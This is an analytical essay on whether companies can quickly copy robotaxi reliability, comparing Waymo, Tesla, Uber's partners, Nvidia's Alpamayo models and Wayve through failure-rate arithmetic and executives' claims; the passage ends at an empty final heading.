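# Is self-driving capability easy to copy? Demonstrated driving and reliable robotaxi service

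## What separates a good demonstration drive from a robotaxi service

A robotaxi service sells rides to the public in cars with no human driver on board. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, runs the largest one in the United States. Tesla, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox and several Chinese companies run others. Many more companies have built cars that drive themselves well for an hour while a person watches. People in the industry disagree about how hard it is to turn such a car into a robotaxi service, and about whether competitors can quickly catch up with a company that has done so. Most of those who take a side have a financial or career interest in the answer.

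Andrej Karpathy, who led AI at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, had his first good demonstration drive in 2013, when a friend at Google's self-driving project took him around Palo Alto, California, for half an hour. The car drove on highways and city streets, and nobody had to intervene. Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* quotes a June 2025 talk in which he called the drive "perfect" and said it had made him think self-driving was imminent. Twelve years after the drive, he still did not consider the problem solved, though he now expected it to be. By then Waymo had more than 1,000 vehicles in California, Arizona and Texas and was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week. The 2013 drive demonstrated a real capability but gave him little basis for predicting when he could buy such a car.

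### What the car does, and what the human was doing

A self-driving system repeats four jobs many times a second. First, it uses data from cameras, radar and, in many designs, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to work out where the lanes, vehicles, people and signals are. Second, it predicts where each vehicle and person may go over the next few seconds. Third, it plans a path and speed that make progress and leave room in case a prediction is wrong. Fourth, it steers, brakes and accelerates to follow that plan. Some companies write separate software for each job. Others train an end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor data directly into a path or control commands, but the network still has to get all four jobs right.

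A human behind the wheel can notice when the self-driving system makes a mistake and take over, which engineers call a disengagement. If the car misjudges a cyclist, for example, the human brakes and the mistake is logged. Without a human driver, the same misjudgement could cause a crash. The car therefore has to recognise when it can't handle a situation, and either stop somewhere safe or ask for help.

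Remote staff replace only part of what the human in the seat was doing. In the same talk, Karpathy said that Waymo's cars look driverless but that there are still "humans in the loop". Waymo uses remote assistance, in which people at a distance advise a car when its software flags uncertainty. Remote driving, in which they steer the car, is different and more demanding. A remote adviser can free a car that has stopped in front of a confusing set of cones, but is much less useful against an error the car has not detected, because no request for help goes out and the time to react may be under a second.

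The industry's terms follow this division of responsibility. In driver assistance, or Level 2 on the scale maintained by the engineering body SAE International, the car steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and is responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which private owners use, is Level 2. In full autonomy, or Level 4, the car drives without a human ready to take over, but only in specified places and conditions. The levels describe who is responsible for the driving, not how well the car drives, so driving well doesn't move a car from Level 2 to Level 4.

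Those limits make up the operating domain: the roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours in which a system may drive itself. Companies widen it in steps, and sometimes it shrinks. Waymo's shrank in November 2026, when the company paused freeway rides in every market after a California order described in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

Driverless miles are miles driven with no human behind the wheel. Waymo calls them rider-only miles, although the car is empty for many of them. "Autonomous miles" can also include miles that a human supervised.

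### Why "99%" needs a unit

Suppose a company announces that its car succeeds 99% of the time. If that means 99% of ten-mile trips need no help, the car fails once in 100 trips, or 1,000 miles. Its failure rate, the number of failures of a stated kind per million miles, is then 1,000. If it means 99% of miles, the car fails ten times as often. Engineers count improvement in "nines". Each tenfold cut in the failure rate adds one nine, as in going from 99% to 99.9% success. In mid-2025 Electrek, a frequent critic of Tesla, estimated that Tesla's supervised system drove a few hundred miles between critical disengagements and that full autonomy required tens of thousands, a gap of about two nines.

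A short drive can hardly detect differences of this size. If failures occur at random at a constant average rate of one every *m* miles, the chance of completing a drive of *d* miles without one is e^(−d/m). Karpathy gave the length of his ride in minutes, but 15 miles is a fair guess. A service with the same failure rate drives far more miles. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, puts Waymo's driverless driving at an average of 3.90 million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026. The table compares the two.

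| Average distance between failures | Chance of a faultless 15-mile drive | Failures per week at 3.9 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 86% | 39,000 |
| 1,000 miles | 98.5% | 3,900 |
| 10,000 miles | 99.85% | 390 |
| 1,000,000 miles | 99.9985% | about 4 |

A passenger who took one ride in each of these four cars would most likely find all four perfect. If the failures were crashes, the operator of the first car would face a disaster within a day.

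A failure rate for self-driving cars means little unless we know which failures it counts. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports the California regulator's figures for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's remote team helped a stopped car 161,824 times, about 4 times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles. Over the same miles, the company reported a collision, however minor, roughly once every 166,000 miles. Stops for help were therefore about 800 times as common as collisions, a difference of almost three nines of reliability.

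Measuring remote help per ride instead of per mile can change the trend. From the second quarter to the third, the rate of remote help per mile did not change. But Waymo drove 18% more miles while giving 3% fewer rides, since much of the extra driving was in empty cars, so remote help per ride went up by about a fifth. The same filing could therefore be used to argue that Waymo's cars had become more dependent on humans or that nothing had changed.

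Much of the difference between one nine of reliability and the next comes from the long tail, the many driving situations that are each rare but together too frequent to ignore, such as a mattress in the lane or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. If there are 10,000 such situations and each occurs once in ten million miles, a car will meet one every 1,000 miles on average. A half-hour drive will usually include none, while Waymo's fleet, which drives 3.9 million miles a week, would meet about 3,900 of them in that time.

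### Four things a rival might copy

"Copying" a self-driving car can mean at least four things, and people who disagree about whether copying one is easy often have different meanings in mind.

A rival might copy the driving behaviour that a passenger or a video viewer can see, such as merging smoothly and stopping at a crossing. Google's car could do much of this in 2013.

A competitor might copy the choice of sensors, the structure of the networks, the training method or the finished software. Some of this spreads easily because engineers publish papers and change employers. But having the software doesn't guarantee how well it will drive in another car. Waymo has all of its own code, yet it put specialists back on board when it began fitting its sixth-generation system to a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. In July 2026, Waymo described this as a phase to validate the technology before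 driverless operation.

A follower might match the leader's measured reliability, meaning its failure rate over driverless miles, even with a completely different design. The leader is the company with the most driverless service in a market, and a follower is a company that tries to match it later. The follower reaches parity when its failure rate is no worse than the leader's for the same kind of failure in the same operating domain. The domain has to be the same because a car that keeps to wide, dry suburban roads can have a low failure rate there but a much higher one in central San Francisco.

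Copying could also mean reproducing the working service, which takes depots, chargers, cleaners, remote staff, insurance, permits and customers as well as a car that drives. Permits can hold up a finished vehicle. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, and according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026), the company announced its first paid rides only days after the US road safety agency had allowed commercial use of vehicles without human controls. Insurance also takes preparation, and Waymo has enlisted the insurer Allianz Partners ahead of its planned launches in London and Munich. The service must also have cars where people want them each day. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before.

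Even a company with a long record opens a city in stages. In July 2026, Waymo said its cars in San Diego would soon drive with nobody behind the wheel, at first for employees only. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reported that in September the company began gradually admitting members of the public who had signed up. On October 14, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in the city could download the app and hail a car.

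The dispute is mostly about measured reliability and the working service. Few people doubt that a competent team can reproduce the visible behaviour, and designs spread regardless of their inventors' wishes. A follower could also achieve either reliability or a service without the other. It might match Waymo's failure rate but have no depots, or it might open a real service with paying customers while its cars fail more often than Waymo's and drive only on easier streets. A rival's new robotaxi launch therefore shows only that a service exists, not that reliability is easy to copy.

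### Who carries the public without a driver in December 2026

Waymo is well ahead in the United States. It provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, according to company figures reported on November 19 in *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). In early September Compton counted 14 cities with public service, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas, possibly because they grouped neighbouring cities differently. California accounts for most of the rides, with about 357,000 a week in September. Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet, but a software recall filed after it paused freeway rides in May covered 3,871 vehicles.

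Tesla is harder to place because its public totals mix different kinds of miles. On December 2, the company said its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. It very probably did. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reported that on September 3 Tesla announced its first million miles without a safety monitor in the car. To add nine million more by December 2, the fleet would have had to average about 700,000 driverless miles a week. Its best week up to late October was 558,000, so it could have reached that average only if its weekly mileage rose steeply in November.

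By Lambert's comparison, Waymo drives about seven times as many driverless miles a week as Tesla. The comparison uses Waymo's spring average and Tesla's best week in the autumn, so if anything it understates Waymo's lead. In Austin, though, Tesla logged 438,000 driverless miles in one week of October, compared with Waymo's spring average of 406,000 a week. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the race "was never a real contest". Tesla has more than 1,300 cars in its fleet, by a partly crowd-sourced count, most of them in Texas and Florida. Its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, carries passengers in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla plans to start service with it in Miami on December 10. Zoox's paid service, in Las Vegas, began only in August.

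Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu, is the largest operator in China with recent figures. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, a summary of Baidu's third-quarter results, reports that it was present in 30 cities as of October and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) in the quarter. The 30 cities seem to include places where Apollo Go only tests, such as London and Hong Kong. The summary gives no weekly ride count, but it reports fully driverless commercial service in Dubai, where the fleet doubled, and says fully driverless orders in Shenzhen grew about 170% over the previous quarter. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, were also selling driverless rides by 2025.

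## The view that the last errors cannot be copied quickly

Elon Musk, Andrej Karpathy and Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, all think that a car that usually drives well is fairly easy to build, but that removing its last errors takes years. If they are right, a company that leads in measured reliability will keep its lead for a long time, whatever its rivals publish or buy. Musk and Dolgov each run a company that claims the lead, and Karpathy used to work at Musk's company.

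### Musk's reply to Nvidia

In January 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia presented Alpamayo, a driving model for carmakers to build on, and people on X asked whether Tesla had met a serious rival. Musk answered, in CBT News' summary, that near-human driving is relatively easy but the rare cases beyond it take many years. Tesla North's *Elon Musk* quotes his estimate that getting from a system that "sort of works" to one much safer than a human takes several years, and that established carmakers will need several more to put the cameras and computers into their cars at scale. He expected competitive pressure on Tesla "in 5 or 6 years, but probably longer". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not dispute Tesla's lead and called its software "state of the art", though he was praising the design and gave no failure rate.

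Carmakers need years to install the hardware, a production delay that a company such as Waymo avoids by equipping its own fleet. The remaining "several years" are for making the system reliable.

CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) also quotes Musk's estimate that safe unsupervised driving needs about 10 billion miles of training data, because reality has "a super long tail of complexity". On that reasoning, a company without a huge fleet of customer cars cannot collect enough examples of rare situations. Tesla had logged nearly 6 billion supervised miles by the end of September 2025. According to Electrek, Musk had earlier indicated that 6 billion would be enough, and he raised the figure after Tesla missed its promise of unsupervised driving by the end of 2025. Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles in May 2026, and Carscoops noted that private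 owners still had no unsupervised version.

Waymo's history is hard to reconcile with that threshold. By August 2024 its cars had driven tens of millions of miles in total and were already carrying passengers without a driver in San Francisco and Phoenix. Lambert put Waymo's driverless total at only 271.3 million miles as of June 2026. Ten billion may be the right order of magnitude for a system that must work on almost any road with cameras alone, but other designs have needed far fewer miles on the road.

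### Why self-driving lost competitors while language models gained them

Dolgov joined Google's self-driving project in 2009 as one of its first engineers. In George and Dolgov (2024), *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver*, the investor David George asked him why language models were already becoming a commodity, with many suppliers and falling prices, while the number of self-driving companies had shrunk.

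Dolgov answered that a self-driving car faces three difficulties at once. The physical world is noisy and keeps producing situations unlike those in the training data. Mistakes can injure people, whereas a chatbot's made-up answers are sometimes harmless or even welcome. The car also has only milliseconds to decide, so it can't wait for a slower, larger model that might handle an odd situation better.

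A newcomer can still produce an impressive car. Dolgov said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in March 2026 that a team with an end-to-end model and a simulator could have "a great demo, like almost out of the box". The team would take an existing vision-language model, which has learned from images and text, and train it further to produce a path for the car instead of a sentence. Waymo's researchers did this in a project called EMMA. Dolgov said such a model drives "pretty darn well" in ordinary conditions but is "orders of magnitude away" from what driverless service requires. His testimony is useful because he is conceding to Waymo's rivals that the visible driving behaviour takes little effort to reproduce.

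He also argued that past advances had made early progress much faster, but none had removed the difficulty at the end. Better image recognition arrived around 2013, followed by the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and then vision-language models. If off-the-shelf parts were enough, he said, the industry would look very different.

That inference from the lack of competitors is weaker now than it was in 2024, because Tesla and Zoox also carry the public without drivers in the United States. Dolgov himself also undercut it in the same interview when he said that Waymo could not have had a successful service in 2015, even knowing what it knows now, because the breakthroughs in AI and computing since then had been critical. Waymo therefore spent some of its long development waiting for tools that a new company has from the start, so its history overstates the time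 that a follower needs. The tools have helped with robotaxi service as well as demonstrations. Waymo took about eight years to get from its first driverless operation to carrying outside riders in four cities, and in early 2026 it opened four more in one day.

### How much work each nine takes

In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy called the road from demonstration to product a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes the same amount of work. He said his five years at Tesla added "maybe three nines or two nines". He also noted that a Carnegie Mellon truck was driving itself on roads in 1986, and he attributed the long delay since then to the serious consequences of failure.

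Dolgov described a much steeper increase, telling the Cheeky Pint podcast that by a standard engineering rule of thumb, each additional nine of reliability takes ten times more work than the one before.

Suppose the leader has reached five nines (99.999%) and a follower three. The follower has done three-fifths of the leader's work by Karpathy's rule, but 1% by Dolgov's. At the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, the two missing nines would take three to five years, which is close to Musk's "several years". By Dolgov's rule, a follower that kept its budget constant would practically never reach five nines.

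Neither man offered measurements. Karpathy was unsure how many nines his own team had gained, and a rule of thumb about engineering in general is weak evidence for a hundredfold difference. Both were describing the work of reaching a nine for the first time. Neither rule accounts for the possibility that a follower may need less work to reach the same nine because it knows which sensors, training methods and tests worked.

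### Waymo's ten lessons

Waymo made its most detailed case in August 2026 in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a post by Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software. Some of the lessons are general engineering advice, such as using fewer and larger models. The lessons relevant to copying describe parts that a rival would need to have together.

Waymo holds that cameras alone cannot support safe driverless service at scale. Its cars also use lidar and radar. Radar measures speed directly and works through fog and heavy rain. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) describes several examples Dolgov gave in a talk that month. In one, during a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera showed almost nothing, but the lidar picked out a pedestrian at the roadside. Combining the sensors can also reveal things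 that no single sensor shows clearly. On Cheeky Pint, Dolgov recalled a car that detected a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. Lidar pulses had bounced under the bus and returned a faint trace of moving feet, which the model had learned to interpret.

Dolgov granted that cameras suffice to "approximately match human performance", but he claimed that with "weak sensing" safety levels off before a car becomes far safer than people. His concession that cameras can roughly match people matters for followers, because a camera-only rival might fall well short of Waymo and still be good enough for regulators and passengers. Those who favour cameras alone deny that this ceiling exists. According to a February 2026 post carried by Finviz, the cameras already "have enough information" and the remaining problem is AI.

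A competitor can buy sensors. Dolgov says Waymo's latest set costs about as much as a high-end driver-assistance system, and that lidar prices are falling in a familiar pattern. If Waymo is right about lidar, some rivals have chosen the wrong sensors, but they could switch.

The lessons about software concern something harder to buy. Tesla and the start-ups Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end models. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had found purely end-to-end systems unable to meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Engineers can't easily see how such a network reaches a decision, and even very large models sometimes invent things. Waymo therefore runs a separate onboard system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and blocks any that violate them.

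Dolgov gave testing as another reason. If a model accepts only raw images, a simulator must generate every camera picture for every test, which is slow and expensive. Waymo's model also uses a simpler description of the scene, made up of objects, lanes, signs and speed limits. Engineers can run many tests on that description alone and use it to define good driving. He still calls Waymo's system end-to-end, because training can adjust all of its layers together. Waymo therefore differs from its rivals mostly in what it has built around the network.

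Waymo uses much of that surrounding machinery to produce and evaluate driving experience. Its simulator runs closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what happens next. If the simulated car brakes, the traffic behind it reacts, as it would not in a replayed recording. A second model, which Waymo calls the Critic, searches both road and simulated driving for poor behaviour. Detailed maps provide the car with stored information about each street and speed up the checks before a new area opens. A safety review combines the measurements with expert judgement to decide whether a version is ready. Dolgov told Michigan Engineering (2025) that the real challenge was building confidence in the technology, more than its capabilities.

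These parts depend on one another. The simulator needs realistic pedestrians and drivers, which Waymo models from real driving. The car's driving model improves by practising in the simulator, where the Critic scores it. The Critic has to learn from real events which behaviour is dangerous. A rival that copied the simulator without the Critic could simulate billions of miles without knowing which of them went badly. This is the best argument that reliability is hard to copy, because it explains why published papers and departing engineers don't give it to rivals.

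The cycle needs driverless miles, which a company gets only after its car is reliable enough to go without a driver. This does not show that a follower is shut out, because Waymo faced the same problem. It began paid driverless service in 2020 in Chandler, Arizona, which Dolgov describes as an area of low to medium complexity, and moved on to harder streets later. Another company can also start on easy streets.

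### Whether driver assistance can grow into full autonomy

In its tenth lesson, Waymo calls improving driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read this as aimed at Tesla, which trains on data from customers' cars, although Waymo did not name Tesla.

This view holds that human supervision hides some errors, because when an attentive driver takes over early, the recording does not show what the car would have done a second later or how other people on the road would have reacted. Waymo says that driving without a human driver brings out new situations that human supervisors and simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". More supervised miles won't provide the missing information if the driver takes over at the critical moment each time.

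On Cheeky Pint, Dolgov was more careful than his company had been in its post. He called driver assistance and full autonomy two different problems but accepted that work on one helps with the other. He said, "I don't want to say you can't make the jump," but he called the jump "qualitative".

Tesla has since made some kind of large improvement. On an earnings call in the summer of 2026, its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, reported 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" and said this validated using only cameras. A column quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026) objected that Tesla decides what "notable" means and that the distance was less than 0.2% of Waymo's. The distance was indeed too short to support Elluswamy's claim. According to Tesla's own safety page, the average American driver has one major collision per 660,000 miles. A car with that rate would have a 56% chance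 of driving 380,000 miles without one.

Tesla's weekly driverless mileage has since exceeded that entire total. Tesla has therefore built a real driverless service by starting from driver assistance, which refutes the tenth lesson if "false summit" means that nobody can do so. It is still unclear whether this approach can match Waymo's failure rate. In August, Electrek said that Tesla's robotaxi data showed a crash rate about three times that of human drivers, even with a safety monitor in the car. That is a bad sign, but the figure comes from a critic and predates most of Tesla's driverless miles.

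### Who has the reliability

Musk used the long tail of rare driving situations to dismiss Nvidia, and Waymo uses it to dismiss Tesla. Each company counts the kind of mile in which it leads. Tesla's 10 billion supervised miles are about 37 times Waymo's driverless total to June, but that total is about 270 times the one million driverless miles that Tesla announced in September. By either company's measure, the other has hardly begun to meet the long tail. Waymo's Dolgov said in 2024 that counting miles is not enough, because the model must learn from the data about the rare cases that matter.

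Karpathy accepts the march of nines but still prefers Tesla's approach. He told Patel that Waymo got an early start by loading its cars with sensors, but that Tesla's approach is "more scalable". That judgement is about cost and reach, so Waymo could still be ahead in reliability today. He also said he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system.

Musk and Dolgov both gain if investors and regulators believe that followers need years to catch up. The long tail also helps Musk excuse Tesla's missed deadlines. Axios pointed out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favor the company because of its head start, and that rapid progress in AI could still open a faster path. Musk and Dolgov may still be right, and few people without a stake in the question have run a driverless fleet.

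The more serious weakness is that Waymo's lessons describe its own systems, and outsiders cannot test the parts of those systems separately. Its public crash record covers only the system as a whole. Thirumalai told Axios that the perception of Waymo's models was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed, but the ten lessons include no failure rates for a Waymo car without lidar, maps or the onboard check. A reader can't tell which of these a rival must copy and which it could replace with something else. The closest thing to an outside test is in Austin, where Waymo, which uses lidar, and Tesla, which doesn't, have similar driverless mileage, though not necessarily on the same streets or at the same hours.

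## The view that many companies can now build a driverless car

On February 4, in Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, why self-driving would not end up with one dominant company, as technologies that need heavy investment often do. Khosrowshahi replied that self-driving "has been solved multiple times by multiple software providers". He named Waymo, which he considers unfinished but already safer than human drivers, and the Chinese companies Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu. He also named four developers that Uber works with (Waabi, Wayve, Nuro and Avride) and Nvidia, which he called "the biggie".

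A month earlier, Musk had said that serious competition was at least five or six years away. If Khosrowshahi is right, it already exists. A company that wants robotaxis could then buy self-driving technology from whichever supplier offers the best terms, and Waymo's long record would amount to a short head start at most.

### Uber's plan to buy from everyone

Uber no longer builds its own robotaxis and instead offers other companies' cars on its app alongside its human drivers. Uber (2026) counted more than 25 self-driving developers as partners in June, and Singh, in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*, counted more than 30 in November, when Zoox's cars joined the app. According to Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Uber offered robotaxis in seven cities in August and expected to offer them in 15 by the end of the year. Khosrowshahi called Waymo a very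 important partner but said he did not want to depend on one supplier.

His main argument is an analogy with language models. A few years ago, he said, many people expected AI to converge on a single foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others build on. Instead, several companies built leading models, and open models followed. He expects the same of driverless cars, which he calls "physical AI". Dolgov had already raised the obvious objection in 2024, that a car's mistakes are more serious than a chatbot's.

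Khosrowshahi also pointed to carmaking, where manufacturing is local and dozens of companies survive. That comparison is limited because one company's driving software could run in many brands of car. He also expects Nvidia's sensors and computers to become the industry standard, in which case many robotaxi brands would share one supplier.

A better argument, which he did not spell out, is that companies have achieved driverless operation with different technology. Waymo uses lidar, detailed maps and a separate onboard check, while Tesla uses cameras and an end-to-end model. Tesla's cars are carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel, which suggests that driverless operation does not depend on methods that only Waymo has.

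Uber is also spending money to help the followers succeed. It has invested in Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks and is moving into robotaxis. In return, Waabi's first 25,000 passenger vehicles will work only on Uber. Uber also aims to collect more than 3 million hours of driving data with Nvidia, including pick-ups and drop-offs, and to share it with all of Uber's partners. Khosrowshahi said data was the one area where a smaller company is at a disadvantage.

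### What a newcomer can get from Nvidia

Nvidia's Alpamayo is a family of driving models with weights (the learned numbers that make up a network) that anyone can download. Each model has two parts. The larger is a vision-language model from Nvidia's Cosmos family, which takes in camera video, the car's recent motion and, optionally, a written instruction such as "turn left at the lights". It generates a short explanation of what the car should do and why. The smaller part, the action expert, turns the larger part's internal representation into a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. It does this by diffusion, starting from random noise and refining it in steps. It represents the path as accelerations and curvatures so that a real car can follow it.

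The two smaller models have 10 billion parameters each, and the newest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion, of which about 2 billion belong to the action expert (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia first released the earlier versions for research and development only, but since August 2026 the licence has allowed developers to use, alter and resell any of the models commercially.

The written explanations are meant to address a complaint by Waymo and others that engineers can't see how an end-to-end model reached a decision. Nvidia first labelled driving clips with the causes of each decision, for example that the car slows because a cyclist is moving into its lane. It trained the model to produce such explanations, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to make the explanation and the path agree. For the first Alpamayo model, Nvidia reported that this last stage improved agreement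 by 37%, but engineers can't tell from that figure how often the two still disagree.

Alpamayo saves a newcomer from training a large driving model from scratch. It can also label the newcomer's own recordings, which Nvidia says takes days instead of months. But the newcomer still has to train the model that goes into the car. Nvidia describes Alpamayo 2 Super as a data-centre model whose outputs developers use to train a smaller one. In Nvidia's tests, Alpamayo 2 Super needed more than 70 gigabytes of memory, while one Thor, Nvidia's chip for cars, has 64. Each developer has to find out how much driving ability the smaller model keeps.

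Nvidia's results for the three generations are below. The path error is the average distance between the path a human driver took and the closest of six paths the model proposed, so lower is better. The closed-loop score comes from AlpaSim, Nvidia's simulator, and higher is better.

| Model | Parameters | Path error | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 Nano | 10 billion | 1.22 m | 0.73 |
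| Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | 10 billion | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

Most of the improvement came between the first two models, which are the same size, but the second used a newer vision-language model and reinforcement learning. More than tripling the parameters after that reduced the path error by half a centimetre, and the ranges of the two closed-loop scores overlap. On these tests, a larger general model did not improve driving much. The path error is also a lenient measure, because it counts only the best of six paths, and a car has to choose one.

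Alongside the models, Nvidia publishes a dataset of about 1,700 hours of driving from 25 countries, cut into twenty-second clips. Every clip has video from seven cameras, nearly all have lidar, and about half have radar. A start-up can download it to see what foreign roads look like instead of sending instrumented cars around the world. But the recordings cover more than 2,500 cities, an average of about 40 minutes per city. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, the dataset covers about 51,000 miles, which Waymo's fleet drives in a little over two hours.

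Nvidia trained Alpamayo 2 Super on about 115,000 hours of video, which it keeps private. A newcomer can use the public data to adapt the model but not to recreate it. The public data's licence is much narrower than the models' licence: it covers only internal development using Nvidia's technology, expires 12 months after the download, and can be revoked. The 3 million hours that Uber and Nvidia want to collect would be about 26 times Nvidia's private collection. Khosrowshahi's description suggests that these will be recordings of human drivers. If so, they will contain rare events but not the mistakes a driverless car would have made in them.

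With AlpaSim, a newcomer doesn't have to write a closed-loop simulator, and a companion program, AlpaGym, trains a driving model inside it. Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* explains that closed-loop training exposes compounding errors that a fixed recording misses. A car that drifts slightly off its path sees a scene that no human driver recorded, and its next decision may be worse.

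Nvidia has published more than 1,500 scenes for the simulator, rebuilt in three dimensions from real drives. Each lasts about 20 seconds, so the total is little more than eight hours. Nvidia also sells tools that vary the traffic, weather and light in such scenes to produce millions of combinations. The newcomer still has to decide which combinations matter and what the car should have done in each. Alpamayo can grade the paths of a smaller model, which is part of what Waymo's Critic does, but a company with no driverless miles has no record of its own cars' dangerous behaviour to check those grades against.

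For the car itself, Nvidia offers a reference design, a ready-made set of sensors and computers that a carmaker can build into its vehicles. The version in Nvidia's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel* has 14 cameras, nine radars, three lidars, 12 ultrasonic sensors and two Thor chips, so that the car can keep driving if a sensor or computer fails. Falling lidar prices, which Dolgov also reports, make such a set affordable to more companies. Using the design saves years of choosing parts and making them work together, but the developer still has to test its software on the finished vehicle, as Waymo is doing with the Ioniq 5.

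Nvidia says that every major robotaxi programme at commercial scale uses some of its technology, but the kinds of use differ widely. Tesla counts because it trains its networks on Nvidia's computers, though it writes its own driving software. For its Alpamayo models, Nvidia names only four organisations (the carmakers Lucid and JLR, Uber, and a research centre at Berkeley) and describes them as interested. Developers had downloaded the models more than 600,000 times by August, but Nvidia warns against treating downloads as production use. It expects the first production cars with models derived from Alpamayo around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

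### Whether general AI removes the head start

The larger part of Alpamayo learned about the world before it learned to drive, which suggests an argument for Khosrowshahi's view. In his interview with Karpathy, Patel raised it as an objection people make to using self-driving to predict how slowly AI agents will arrive. The argument is that much of the time spent on self-driving went into making perception reliable and giving the car enough common sense for scenes slightly unlike its training data, and that models trained on images and text now provide both "for free". For example, developers don't have to train the model specifically to handle a person waving traffic down a different road. Patel compared putting today's AI to work in a new field with taking a self-driving car to a new city, which is hard "but not like a 10-year-long task".

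The argument applies to the long tail of rare situations that followers must handle. Photographs of mattresses, parades and fallen trees are plentiful on the internet, and a model trained on them may recognise a mattress in the road even if no car in its maker's fleet has met one. A follower would then start with much of what the leader spent years learning from its fleet. Musk's estimate of 10 billion miles assumes instead that a car company must collect its own examples of rare situations.

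One of Nvidia's own tests supports this view. It measured how well models reason about unusual driving scenes. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, ahead of 0.433 for Alpamayo 2 Super, which was trained on 115,000 hours of driving. But the test didn't measure whether a model can turn that reasoning into a path within a fraction of a second on the car's own computer, which a driverless car must do.

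Karpathy was doubtful, telling Patel in late 2025, "I don't know how much we're getting for free." He said that general models are still fallible and have gaps that people need to fill. He thought that a special-purpose task like driving may even be harder in one respect, because it doesn't emerge from more general work that a company is already doing at scale. General models have improved since then, so his point about their fallibility is somewhat weaker. His point about special-purpose tasks still holds, since Alpamayo needed its own driving data, action expert and reinforcement learning.

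Reasoning seems to help a car drive. On a set of difficult scenes, Nvidia found that training a model with explanations and high-level decisions reduced its path error by 43%. In closed-loop simulation, the first Alpamayo model had 35% fewer close encounters than a version that produced only paths. These gains are useful, but it would take about five successive 35% cuts in failures to add one nine of reliability, which is a tenfold reduction.

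General models could remove most of the work of recognising strange things and still leave a follower well behind in reliability. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a car meets some rare situation every 1,000 miles. If a general model's knowledge lets the car handle 99% of these situations safely, it still fails once every 100,000 miles, and a fleet that drives as much as Waymo's would have 39 such failures a week. I expect general models to shorten the early years of development a great deal and the later years by less, though nobody has published a measurement that separates the two.

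### Wayve and the unfamiliar city

Wayve, a London company, makes the boldest claim for a general driving model. It trains one end-to-end model on driving from many places and argues that the model can drive in a new city without preparation for that city, as a human driver can. Waymo, by contrast, makes a detailed map of an area before it starts service there. If Wayve is right, a leading company's work in Phoenix or San Francisco gives it little advantage in Tokyo.

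Carmakers find the idea attractive because they sell the same car in many countries. Nissan is building a prototype robotaxi with Wayve's software and Nvidia's reference design, and Stellantis is working with Wayve and Uber on driverless services. In August, Khosrowshahi told investors that Wayve had received a permit in Britain, and he listed London and Tokyo among the launches to come that year. The two cities are a sensible test of the claim because traffic keeps to the left in both, but signs, street layouts and driving habits differ.

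A permit and a launch plan don't provide a failure rate, however, and Uber usually launches robotaxis in a city with a human still in the vehicle. Supervised driving in many cities is also a poor test of whether serious errors are rare enough to remove the human. If a car made one serious error every 10,000 miles, it would have an 86% chance of completing a 15-mile drive in each of 100 unfamiliar cities, 1,500 miles in all, without one. That would be good evidence that the model can cope with unfamiliar streets, but almost no evidence that it could do so without a human. Wayve's claim about generalisation could be correct even if its cars were far less reliable than Waymo's.

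### What "solved" means

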